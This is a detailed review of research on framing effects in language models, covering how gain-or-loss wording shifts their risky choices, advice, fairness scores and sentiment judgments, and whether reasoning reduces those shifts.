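One way around uniform answers is to keep changing the options until the model switches. Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, did this with eight models. The model plays the commander of a rescue operation after an earthquake, a wildfire or a chemical spill. One option has a 60% chance of saving 40 people, and the other has a 40% chance of saving *N* people. When *N* is 60, both save 24 people on average:

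0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60 = 24

The model divides seven points between the options, so it can't split them evenly. Cohen and colleagues asked each question 50 times and averaged the points. They doubled *N* if the safer option got more points and halved it if the riskier one did, until they had one value where the model preferred the safer option and one where it preferred the riskier one. They then kept testing the midpoint until the two values were at most five people apart. The result is the model's tipping point. A model that always prefers the option with the higher average outcome has a tipping point of 58, 60 or 62, and the procedure can't be more precise than that.

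Some prompts also stated each option's expected value, for example "24 lives saved". Six models had median tipping points between 58 and 62 with or without that line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tipping point of 74 without it, meaning the riskier option had to save nearly 30 people on average before the model favored it over a safer option that saved 24. With the line, its tipping point fell to 66. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 80 to 62, but the estimate of 80 was too imprecise to rule out no change.

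Individual answers showed the effect in more models. Four models gave the option with the lower average more points in more than one answer, and all four did so less often when the prompt stated the averages. At values of *N* tested in both searches, the reduction ranged from 12.5 to 29.1 percentage points.

Cohen and colleagues relate this to framing effects because the added line follows from numbers already in the prompt, which leaves the outcomes and probabilities unchanged. But the line could also hint that the user cares about the average, and a model might follow that hint. The experiment also does not vary gain and loss wording, and neither option has a certain outcome.

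These results seem to conflict with Chandramouli and Gernand's. Most of the models in one study chose almost exactly by the averages, while all of the models in the other changed their choices with the wording. The studies had no models in common, which may partly explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues also kept each provider's default settings, so their sample may include models that reasoned before answering.

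But the same model could produce both results. In Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak problem, the sure option and the gamble both save exactly 200 people on average. If a model compares averages, even a very slight preference for the option that sounds better could decide every answer and create a framing gap of 100 points. In the rescue problem, the same preference might only move the tipping point from 62 to 58.

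The framing gap measures how often wording changes the choice, and the tipping point can measure how large a difference between the options the wording can outweigh. Neither team combined the two measures, but one could do so by running the search twice, once with outcomes described as lives saved and once as deaths. If the two tipping points were 60 and 62, the wording would change the choice only when the options were nearly equal, which does little harm. If they were 60 and 120, the wording could make the model pass up an option that saves up to twice as many people on average.

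One result suggests that framing can affect a model's choice even when the options have different average outcomes. In the reserve fund scenario, the midpoint of the stated range for the chance of success is 30%, so the gamble would keep $180,000 on average, less than the sure $200,000. After reading cards, GPT-4o-mini took the sure option in all 90 runs that described it as preserving $200,000, but in only 19 of 90 runs that said $400,000 would be lost. Unless it assumed a chance of success above one in three, it chose the option with the lower average in most of the runs with the loss wording. This scenario also resembles the well-known disease problem less than the outbreak scenario does.

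### Older models and current ones

Chandramouli and Gernand ran their tests in November 2026, but on older models. Their versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o date from July and August 2024, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. They tested no Anthropic models. Cohen and colleagues tested newer models, released between July 2025 and February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok-4. Neither study covers the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

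The older results still matter to anyone who runs one of these models, for instance because it is cheap or its weights are free to download. They are a weak guide to newer models, especially those that reason before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, as Chandramouli and Gernand summarize it, found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to whether options were worded as gains or losses.

Results on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, are another reason not to assume that current models behave alike. In tests reported in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 showed shifts of more than 40 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable shift.

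## Described attributes and advice in models

Wording also affects a language model's answers when people ask whether a medicine works, whether an investment is wise or whether a customer's review is favorable. Such questions are much more common than requests to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one test of seven models, nearly a third of the recommendations changed when the same odds were given as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success. But many studies of judgment and advice also change the facts or suggest an answer, which makes them weaker evidence about description invariance.

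### Ratings of a single percentage

The simplest tests copy human experiments on attribute framing, such as the one that described beef as "75% lean" or "25% fat". In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT rated how well a medicine worked on a scale from 1 to 7. It answered 5 in all 11 trials with a positive description and 4 in all 11 with a negative one. People's averages were 5.2 and 4.6. Both effects go in the same direction, but their sizes are hard to compare because ChatGPT answered in whole numbers and gave the same answer every time for each description. The 11 repeated trials therefore add little information beyond the first, and a small shift in ChatGPT's underlying tendency could have changed every answer from 5 to 4.

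Malberg and colleagues included a similar test in their benchmark. Each prompt describes something by either a percentage on one measure or the remainder on the opposite measure, and the model rates the thing described. For example, a manager might read that 80% of deliveries arrive on time or that 20% arrive late. The framing scores that Itzhak and colleagues reported for OLMo and T5 come from this benchmark, so they measure framing in the strict sense as long as the individual prompts follow the design.

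### Advice about the same odds

The largest strict test of advice is *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both versions end by asking what the user should do. Each scenario appeared at four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), and two people checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision.

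The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and score the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, each covering one model, one scenario and one probability. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases. The other six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 22% to 33% of cases.

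The advice switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of the comparisons. Of the 2,153 changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", so an evaluation that counted only complete reversals would have missed nearly all of them. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 cases), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases). These two make up 92% of the changes, and in both the loss wording made the advice less favorable.

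Changes to or from "uncertain" could still affect what a user does, since "no" discourages an investment more than "uncertain" does. Three people who didn't know which wording the model had seen rated 140 pairs of responses on five-point scales. On average, they rated responses to the loss wording higher for how risky they made the action seem (3.51 against 3.24) and how directly they guided the user towards a decision (3.55 against 3.23). These differences are modest, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately.

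The size of the effect also depended on the odds. The last two columns show how much higher the models' scores were under loss wording.

| Chance of success | Chance stated in the loss wording | Risk score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 40% | 60% | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.11 | −0.14 |

Both differences shrink as the number in the loss wording gets smaller. This may be because the models respond partly to the size of the number, so that an 80% chance of failure affects their answers more than a 20% chance of success.

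### Ordinary variation between answers

The share of answers that change between the two wordings is harder to interpret than a framing gap, because random changes add to the share but cancel out in the gap. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would change its answer half the time.

To measure this random variation, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models 32 of the scenarios, rewritten in a conversational style, and ran every prompt three times. They compared each answer with the other answers to the same wording and with the answers to the opposite wording. Suppose a model answers "yes", "yes" and "uncertain" to the gain wording and "uncertain" three times to the loss wording. Comparing answers within each wording gives six pairs, three per wording, and two of them disagree (33%). Comparing each gain answer with each loss answer gives nine pairs, and six of them disagree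 (67%). If wording made no difference, the two rates would be equal on average.

Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when the wordings were opposite. Random variation therefore explains only about a fifth of the disagreement between gain and loss answers.

This baseline repeats identical text, so it doesn't include the effect of small changes in phrasing. Two gain wordings of the same scenario might also get different answers, as they did from some models in the choices between sure options and gambles.

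Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared the effects of framing changes and ordinary paraphrases. They gave three small models moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, then changed the values the text emphasized, the time horizon of the consequences or the vividness of the options. These changes reversed 28.6% of decisions on average, while plain paraphrases reversed about 18%. Vivid wording reversed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. Emphasizing different values had the largest effect, reversing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for the matching paraphrases.

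Even the difference from the paraphrases doesn't measure framing alone. One example changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could accept either description and reject the other. Hwang and colleagues also chose each change to push the model away from its original decision, so their rates are higher than a randomly chosen frame would produce.

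*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect of wording on answers to medical questions. Eight models read summaries of clinical trials and answered pairs of questions, such as how effective and how ineffective a treatment is. Another model judged that the two answers drew the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. The difference of about four points is statistically significant, but the answers disagreed in about 24% of pairs even when both questions were positive.

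Some of those pairs also differ in content. For example, a friend says the treatment worked in one question and that it didn't in the other, which gives the model different evidence. The baseline also never repeats the negative question. If negative questions draw more variable answers, answers to mixed pairs would agree less often even if neither wording pushed them in a particular direction.

The models may have been more consistent here because they had trial results to rely on. But Yun and colleagues measured how models summarized evidence, while Zhang and colleagues measured what models recommended. A model could summarize the same evidence consistently and still give different advice.

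### Putting the odds in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect with a method they call probability canonicalization. It converts each statement of the odds to a standard form, the remedy that Tversky and Kahneman described for people. For the loss version of the startup question, it works like this:

1. Find the stated chance and the outcome it refers to. Here, there is a 40% chance of no positive outcome.
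2. Calculate the chance of the opposite outcome: 100% − 40% = 60%.
3. Write one sentence that gives both chances, always in the same order. It says that the probability of a positive outcome is 60% and the probability of no positive outcome is 40%.
4. Replace the original statement with this sentence, leave the rest of the question alone and ask the model for its advice.

The gain version starts with the 60% and ends with the same sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on the three models and 32 scenarios from the repeated runs, along with an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative.

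| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Changed between "yes" and "no" | Increase in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 0.95% | 0.36 |
| Conversational | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Conversational, with the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalized | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Canonicalization reduced the rate of changed recommendations to about the 7.1% that came from random variation. This should be expected, because the model receives the same prompt twice once both versions contain the same sentence. The result confirms that the way the odds were stated caused the earlier disagreement and that software can remove it, but it does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording. The instruction tests this better because it leaves the original statement in place, and it removed only a third of the changes.

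The method is also easier to apply in an experiment than in practice. Zhang and colleagues knew the odds in every prompt and could simply insert the standard sentence. A real assistant would have to find the odds in a user's message, and many messages contain none. Even when the assistant found them, inserting the standard sentence would leave the frame intact in a remark such as "I'm worried this will fail".

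The standard sentence is also a description. It puts the good outcome first, and the advice might change if the bad outcome came first. In DeKay's experiment, wording still affected people's responses when both descriptions were complete. Researchers could check models for the same tendency by comparing their advice when told "60% succeed and 40% do not succeed" with their advice when told "40% fail and 60% do not fail". Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can be consistent and still give bad advice.

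### Opposite questions in fairness tests

Unlike a stated probability, most sentences have no obvious complement. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models write the opposite version of a question themselves, to make the models' answers to fairness tests more consistent.

Their main test is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. A short scenario mentions people from two groups but doesn't give enough information to answer the question that follows, so the correct answer is "Unknown". Some questions are negative, for instance asking who did badly at a task, while others are neutral or positive. A positive bias score means that the model's answers tend to follow stereotypes, and a negative score means they tend to go against them. Lim and colleagues define:

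framing disparity = (bias score on positive questions) − (bias score on negative questions)

A small Llama 3.2 model scored −13.3 on the positive questions about disability and 28.1 on the negative ones. A tester who asked only the positive questions would have concluded that the model leaned against the stereotype. Across the benchmark, bias was about twice as large on negative questions as on positive ones. On another benchmark, in which prompts invite the model to endorse stereotypes, all eight models instead gave more harmful responses to the positive prompts than to the negative ones, perhaps because a flattering stereotype is harder to recognize as harmful.

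Framing disparity shows how much a fairness score depends on which questions the tester asks, but it doesn't measure description invariance. "Who did well?" and "Who did badly?" are opposite questions that usually have different answers when the facts are known. The paper's opening example has a similar problem. It pairs the claim that men are more rational than women with the claim that women are more emotional than men, and a person could believe either one without the other.

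The DeFrame method has three stages, which take four calls to the model instead of one. First, the model answers the question and rewrites the question with the opposite wording. It then uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently. Finally, it revises its first answer to follow the guideline. On BBQ, DeFrame cut framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on average across the eight models. Other debiasing prompts also reduced bias but often left more of the disparity.

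Lim and colleagues added the stages one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the absolute value of the disparity for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| With revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| With revision and a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Full method, with the opposite question | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Asking only for a revision removed most of the disparity for disability and race but increased it for gender. The opposite question helped most with disability and made little difference for the other categories. Much of DeFrame's benefit for this model therefore came from letting it try again with a guideline.

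A model could also get a perfect result by answering "Unknown" to everything, which would give it a bias score and a disparity of zero. Questions that lack a key fact can't reveal this, so a tester would also need scenarios that identify the right person, to check that the revised answers still use the information.

### Questions that name an answer

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark in which "framing" has yet another meaning. They collected cases from law, finance and medicine and asked nine open models about each case in many ways. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. Legal experts had classified the problem as one about courts. One version of the question names this correct answer by asking whether it is a courts question, and another names a wrong answer by asking whether it is a consumer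 question.

The evidence stays the same, but the right answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so these are two different questions, not two descriptions of one. Some versions also point to a fact that supports the wrong answer, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the store. Kim and colleagues distinguish their test from sycophancy because the user states no opinion and doesn't push back. But by Loftus and Palmer's definition, a question that suggests its own answer is leading, even if it is polite and neutral in tone. The benchmark mostly measures how easily models accept a suggestion.

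By that measure, the effect is large. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question named no option, 70% to 90% when it named the correct one and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Smaller models generally followed the suggestion more. A model that always accepted the named option would score 100% when that option was correct and 0% when it was wrong. When the question gave no supporting fact for the named option, Mistral 7B scored 88% and 28%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 67% and 61%.

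Kim and colleagues emphasize a stricter score, which credits a model for a case only if it answers every version correctly. All nine models scored 0.0% on yes–no questions and between 1.4% and 35.2% on multiple-choice questions. These scores are low partly because each case has so many versions, on average about 63 yes–no questions and 33 multiple-choice questions. A model that got 95% of yes–no questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would answer all 63 correctly for 4% of cases.

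Another weakness of the yes–no questions is that the models got 52% to 61% of them right, when guessing would get 50%. Some of these questions have the form "This is not a courts question, correct?", and a bare "no" in reply is ambiguous even between people. The zeros may therefore reflect difficulty with the task or the format as much as the effect of suggestion.

Details about the user can also change a model's advice for reasons other than framing. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude advised on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysms. When the prompts described the patients in the third person, every model committed to a recommendation in every case. When anxious patients described the same aneurysms in the first person, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases. This resembles the move to "uncertain" in the advice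 about odds, but a patient's anxiety about treatment is new information that a doctor might reasonably consider.

### Reviews with an added clause

Some researchers ask whether models respond to wording in the same way as people. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, built the WildFrame dataset to test this. They took 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half of them clearly positive and half clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment. In their illustration, "I won the highest prize" becomes "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way".

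Five people then judged whether each extended sentence was positive or negative overall, and the sentence's score, from 0 to 5, was the number whose judgment matched the added clause. Because these people worked online and might have used a language model, Lior and colleagues compared some of their answers with those of eight graduate students who worked without one.

The added clause about losing one's friends introduces a new fact, so a reader who becomes less positive after learning it doesn't violate description invariance. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that they use a broad definition of framing. Their checks show that the clause's content matters. When another model rephrased the clause but kept its meaning, the tested models kept their positive or negative judgment in over 70% of cases. When that other model wrote a new clause with different facts, the tested models changed their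 judgment in about 55% of cases.

All eleven models tested were instruction-tuned, and they shifted on roughly the same sentences as people did. The correlation between a model's shifts and the human scores was lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.52, followed by GPT-4o at 0.57. GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, about the same as some much smaller open models. Adding a positive clause to a complaint generally shifted both people and models more than adding a complaint to praise, though GPT-4o was an exception.

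A model can have a low correlation with people because it resists framing or because it shifts on different sentences than they do. When a review said "I love it! But it's too expensive", people treated the price as a minor complaint, while GPT-5-mini judged the whole review negative. People were also more willing to see something positive in accounts of serious harm, such as childhood abuse that "provides a chance for resilience and growth", while GPT-5-mini still judged them negative. A model could also shift twice as often as people and still have a high correlation if it shifted most on the sentences where people shifted most. With only five ratings per sentence, the human scores are noisy, so even a model that perfectly matched the average reader would have a correlation below 1.

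The correlation rose with each newer GPT model. Lior and colleagues suggest that RLHF may encourage human-like judgments, but they couldn't isolate its effect because they tested no base models.

### Whether a model should respond as people do

Lior and colleagues think that whether models should have human-like sensitivity to framing depends on the task. They suggest that it may help in education and mental health, where encouraging words can motivate people, but that consistency matters more in legal and regulatory work.

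The case for models matching human framing effects is strongest when the task is to predict people's reactions. A shop that uses a model to sort reviews wants to know whether its customers are happy, so a model that classifies "I love it! But it's too expensive" as a rejection has made a mistake. A hospital might want to know how patients will react to a leaflet that lists deaths instead of survivors. A model that predicted the same reaction to either wording would give the hospital a wrong answer.

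Advice may also reasonably depend on wording, because a speaker's choice of words can convey information. A user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be reluctant to invest, and advice should take account of what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues accept that different answers may sometimes be justified when a prompt contains little information about the user's preferences.

But reluctance can't explain all of their results, since the models also gave the action a higher risk score under loss wording, and an investor's nervousness doesn't make a startup riskier. The higher scores might be defensible, because none of the prompts specifies how bad a failure would be, and someone who mentions failure may have more to lose. But that is a lot to infer from one phrase, and a careful adviser would ask about the consequences.

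The case for consistency is that people with the same facts and aims should get the same advice. Otherwise, a company could make its product look safer to an AI assistant by publishing success rates instead of failure rates, and the user might never see the page the assistant read.

These positions are compatible if the model keeps its predictions about people separate from its advice. It could predict that patients will think less of a treatment after reading its failure rate, and still make the same recommendation whether it reads the success rate or the failure rate. WildFrame tests something close to the first ability, and Zhang and colleagues test the second, but with different models and materials. Giving one model both tasks with the same pairs of descriptions would show whether it can predict a framing effect in others without showing one in its own advice.

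## Whether reasoning removes the effect in models

In tests that changed the wording but kept the outcomes the same, some models that reason before answering changed their answers. Researchers often describe reasoning models as insensitive to gain and loss framing, but the main evidence is an experiment that replaced winning money with losing it, which changes the outcomes as well as the words.

Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), as Chandramouli and Gernand summarize their work, found that intuitive errors appeared as language models grew larger and mostly disappeared in later chat models, including ChatGPT. This made it reasonable to expect that reasoning would also help with framing. But many of these errors were on cognitive-reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer that a model can catch by checking its arithmetic. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and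 the bat costs $1 more than the ball, ten cents seems right for the ball. The two would then cost $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. In the disease problem, checking the arithmetic can't rule out either program, because both save 200 people on average.

### Three pairs of gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. Seven were commercial or widely used models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, seven were smaller open models, and six were intermediate versions of one open family, Olmo 3. All of them chose between the options in the same three pairs, once with the amounts as gains and once with them as losses.

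| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B | Better average when winning | Better average when losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B | A |

Every model answered each of 324 questions ten times. The prompt stated the odds in 36 of the questions and listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option in the other 288. The questions also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice.

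The models fell into two groups. Across all the questions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the better average outcome. For the leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, though Ge and colleagues had picked pairs of options for which people tend not to choose the one with the better average. Neither group of models chose much like people; the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

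Conversational models also changed their choices more than the leading reasoning models did when a list of payoffs replaced the stated odds. This isn't a framing effect, because a list of payoffs and a stated probability give different evidence. An outcome with a 10% chance on each draw has about a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 draws (0.9²⁰). Someone who sees only such a list has good reason to value the option differently from someone who knows the odds.

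### Where the two kinds of model diverge

The open models allow a closer comparison, because their developers released conversational and reasoning versions of similar size from the same family. Ge and colleagues fitted each model's choices with a version of prospect theory that includes two measures of decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. A model with a decisiveness near zero splits its choices about evenly whatever the options are worth. At 1,000, the highest value the fitting allowed, it takes the option it values more almost every time. These are the results when the prompt stated the odds:

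| Family | Conversational version, gains | Conversational version, losses | Reasoning version, gains | Reasoning version, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every pair of models, the reasoning version was more decisive, and the fitted curves predicted its choices better. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two kinds of model. The benefit didn't always extend to lists of past payoffs, where the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 had a decisiveness of only 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses. Decisiveness values of 0.01 are ambiguous because each pair of options appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would split its choices evenly and look indecisive.

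Olmo 3's developers also released versions from each stage of training: supervised training on example responses, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally reinforcement learning. The table gives decisiveness for gains, then for losses.

| Stage completed | Conversational version, stated odds | Reasoning version, stated odds | Reasoning version, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
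| Supervised training | 309 / 130 | 1,000 / 509 | 22 / 11 |
| Preference training | 320 / 142 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Reinforcement learning | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds were stated, the two versions already differed after supervised training, and the later stages changed little. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that supervised training is the main source of the difference. The last column fits that suggestion less well, because when the reasoning version had to work from past payoffs, it became decisive only after preference training.

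The developers began the conversational version's supervised training from the reasoning version's supervised checkpoint, which already followed the averages closely when the odds were stated. Training on conversational examples then made the model less decisive. Either it lost some of its ability to compare gambles, or it kept the ability but stopped working through the numbers before answering. The fitted values don't show which happened. Testing a single model with its reasoning switched on and off would be more informative.

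### When a complete reversal counts as consistency

The claim that reasoning models ignore framing rests on a measure that Ge and colleagues call frame consistency. Let *p*(gain) be the share of answers that choose a given option when the amounts are gains, and *p*(loss) the share that choose the same option when they are losses. Then:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

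A perfect score of 1 requires *p*(gain) to equal 1 − *p*(loss), so a model that always takes an option as a gain must never take it as a loss. Someone who chooses by average outcome would behave this way, because the option with the higher average gain also has the higher average loss. The formula therefore makes sense as a test of whether a model chooses by average outcome.

It doesn't test description invariance. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so a change in choice between them would be a reflection effect. The formula can't detect the usual human version of that effect either. Consider the second pair, with a sure 3,500 and an 80% chance of 5,000. The classic human pattern is to take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss. Someone who always did this would have *p*(gain) = 1 and *p*(loss) = 0 for the sure option:

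1 − |1 − (1 − 0)| = 1

Someone who followed the averages would do the opposite in both versions and also score 1. The next table applies the formula to other choosers, including the people in two experiments by Kahneman and Tversky.

| Chooser | Sure option, gains | Sure option, losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic human pattern at full strength | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Follows the averages in the second pair | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
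| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| People choosing between 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, in 1979 | 80% | 8% | 0.88 |
| People in the original disease problem, in 1981 | 72% | 22% | 0.94 |
| Always takes the sure option | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The last two rows show what this formula would give for the disease problem. The original participants, with their 50-point framing gap, would score 0.94. A respondent who recognized that the two versions were the same and took the sure program both times would score zero.

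The formula may also explain why people seemed much less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. For people, *p* is the share of a crowd that chooses an option. When the amounts were losses, the fitted decisiveness for people was close to zero, so the crowd was split about evenly. If exactly half choose an option when it is presented as a loss, the score can't fall below 0.5, and it is 0.9 if 60% choose that option when it is presented as a gain. A model that always gives the same answer to the same framing can score below 0.5.

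Choosing by position can also lower the score. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the order stays the same while gains become losses, as the paper's definitions imply. Then *p*(gain) and *p*(loss) are both 1 or both 0, and frame consistency is zero, even though gains and losses had no effect on the model's choice. Order strongly influenced the conversational models, so some of their apparent sensitivity to framing may be sensitivity to position.

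Chandramouli and Gernand, among others, summarize the result without mentioning that the outcomes changed. Ge and colleagues established the narrower result that reasoning models usually find the option with the better average payoff, when there is one, whether the amounts are gains or losses.

### Choosing between equal averages

Both programs in the disease problem save an average of 200 lives, so comparing averages can't settle the choice. Stating the averages in the prompt, as Cohen and colleagues did in their rescue scenarios, wouldn't help either. A model would need another basis for choosing. It might always choose the certain option, which would make it consistent, or it might choose whichever option sounds better.

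Ge and colleagues' estimates show that their three pairs reveal little about such a choice. They fitted GPT-5.1's choices in two ways. One fit gave exponents of 0.87 for the value curve and 0.81 for the probability weights, and the other gave 1.33 and 1.16. Both reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly when the odds were stated. The table applies each fit to the disease problem, counting 600 lives as 1 and assuming that the loss wording makes the model count deaths from a reference point where nobody dies.

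| Value exponent | Weight exponent | Sure program, gain wording | Gamble, gain wording | Sure program, loss wording | Gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.385 | 0.353 | −0.703 | −0.619 |
| 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.232 | 0.305 | −0.583 | −0.681 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The fit in the top row predicts that GPT-5.1 would choose the sure program under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. Because GPT-5.1 is so decisive, the framing gap would be nearly 100 points. The fit in the middle row predicts a gap of nearly −100. The bottom row represents a chooser that follows averages exactly, so the options tie in both versions. The same choices about money are therefore compatible with a huge framing effect in either direction, or with none. GPT-5.1 might also convert deaths to survivors before choosing, in which case its reference point would not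 move and there would be no gap. A test of framing has to establish whether it makes that conversion, and the three pairs don't require it to.

Reasoning should help more when the wording hides a difference between the options. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. Their example of framing is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 11% mortality means 89% survival. This tests whether a model makes the conversion, and it has a right answer, unlike a test of whether two equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice.

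The reasoning models did well on the framing questions. On a scale where 1 means no biased answers, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.37 for framing, and a model of the same size trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.83. Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the standard version scored 0.42 and the reasoning version 0.71. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 scored 0.70, and the reasoning version was only slightly better at 0.72. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had the highest score, 0.94. Knipper and colleagues did not find comparable gains from reasoning on the other biases, perhaps because fewer of those questions come down to a simple conversion.

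### Advice from models that reason

The advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which stated the same odds as a chance of success or a chance of failure, provides some of the best evidence on equivalent wordings. Their seven models include both reasoning and conversational models, though they didn't set out to compare the two.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between "yes" and "no" | Increase in risk score under loss wording |
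|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B a higher output limit than the other models because it wrote out its reasoning at such length. It changed its recommendation least often, but still in more than a fifth of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in about a third, slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini's risk score moved about three times as far.

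Except for Qwen's visible trace, Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the models reasoned, so the table can't give a reliable estimate of reasoning's effect. It does show that reasoning doesn't always make advice independent of wording. The startup question is also hard to answer by calculating expected value, because it states the chance of a good outcome but not how much the user would gain or lose.

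The size of the effect also depends on the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14% of comparisons, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Answers with visible reasoning also shifted much less in Wang and Zhang's voting problem. Reasoning may well reduce the effect in some settings without removing it.

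### Switching reasoning on and off

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. He gave seven models from four families 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. He tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so he compared them with conversational models from the same families.

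A model's bias score here was the average shift in its answers between the control and treatment versions of a scenario, as a fraction of the answer scale. Across all six biases, the reasoning models scored 0.03 higher than the models they were compared with, regardless of the direction of the shifts. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

On the five framing scenarios alone, the average score was −0.34, so the models shifted by about a third of the scale in the opposite direction from people. All seven models had a negative framing score, whether they reasoned or not, and more reasoning did not reliably bring the score closer to zero. A large shift in either direction violates description invariance equally, but a test that counts only human-like answers would have recorded this shift as resistance to framing.

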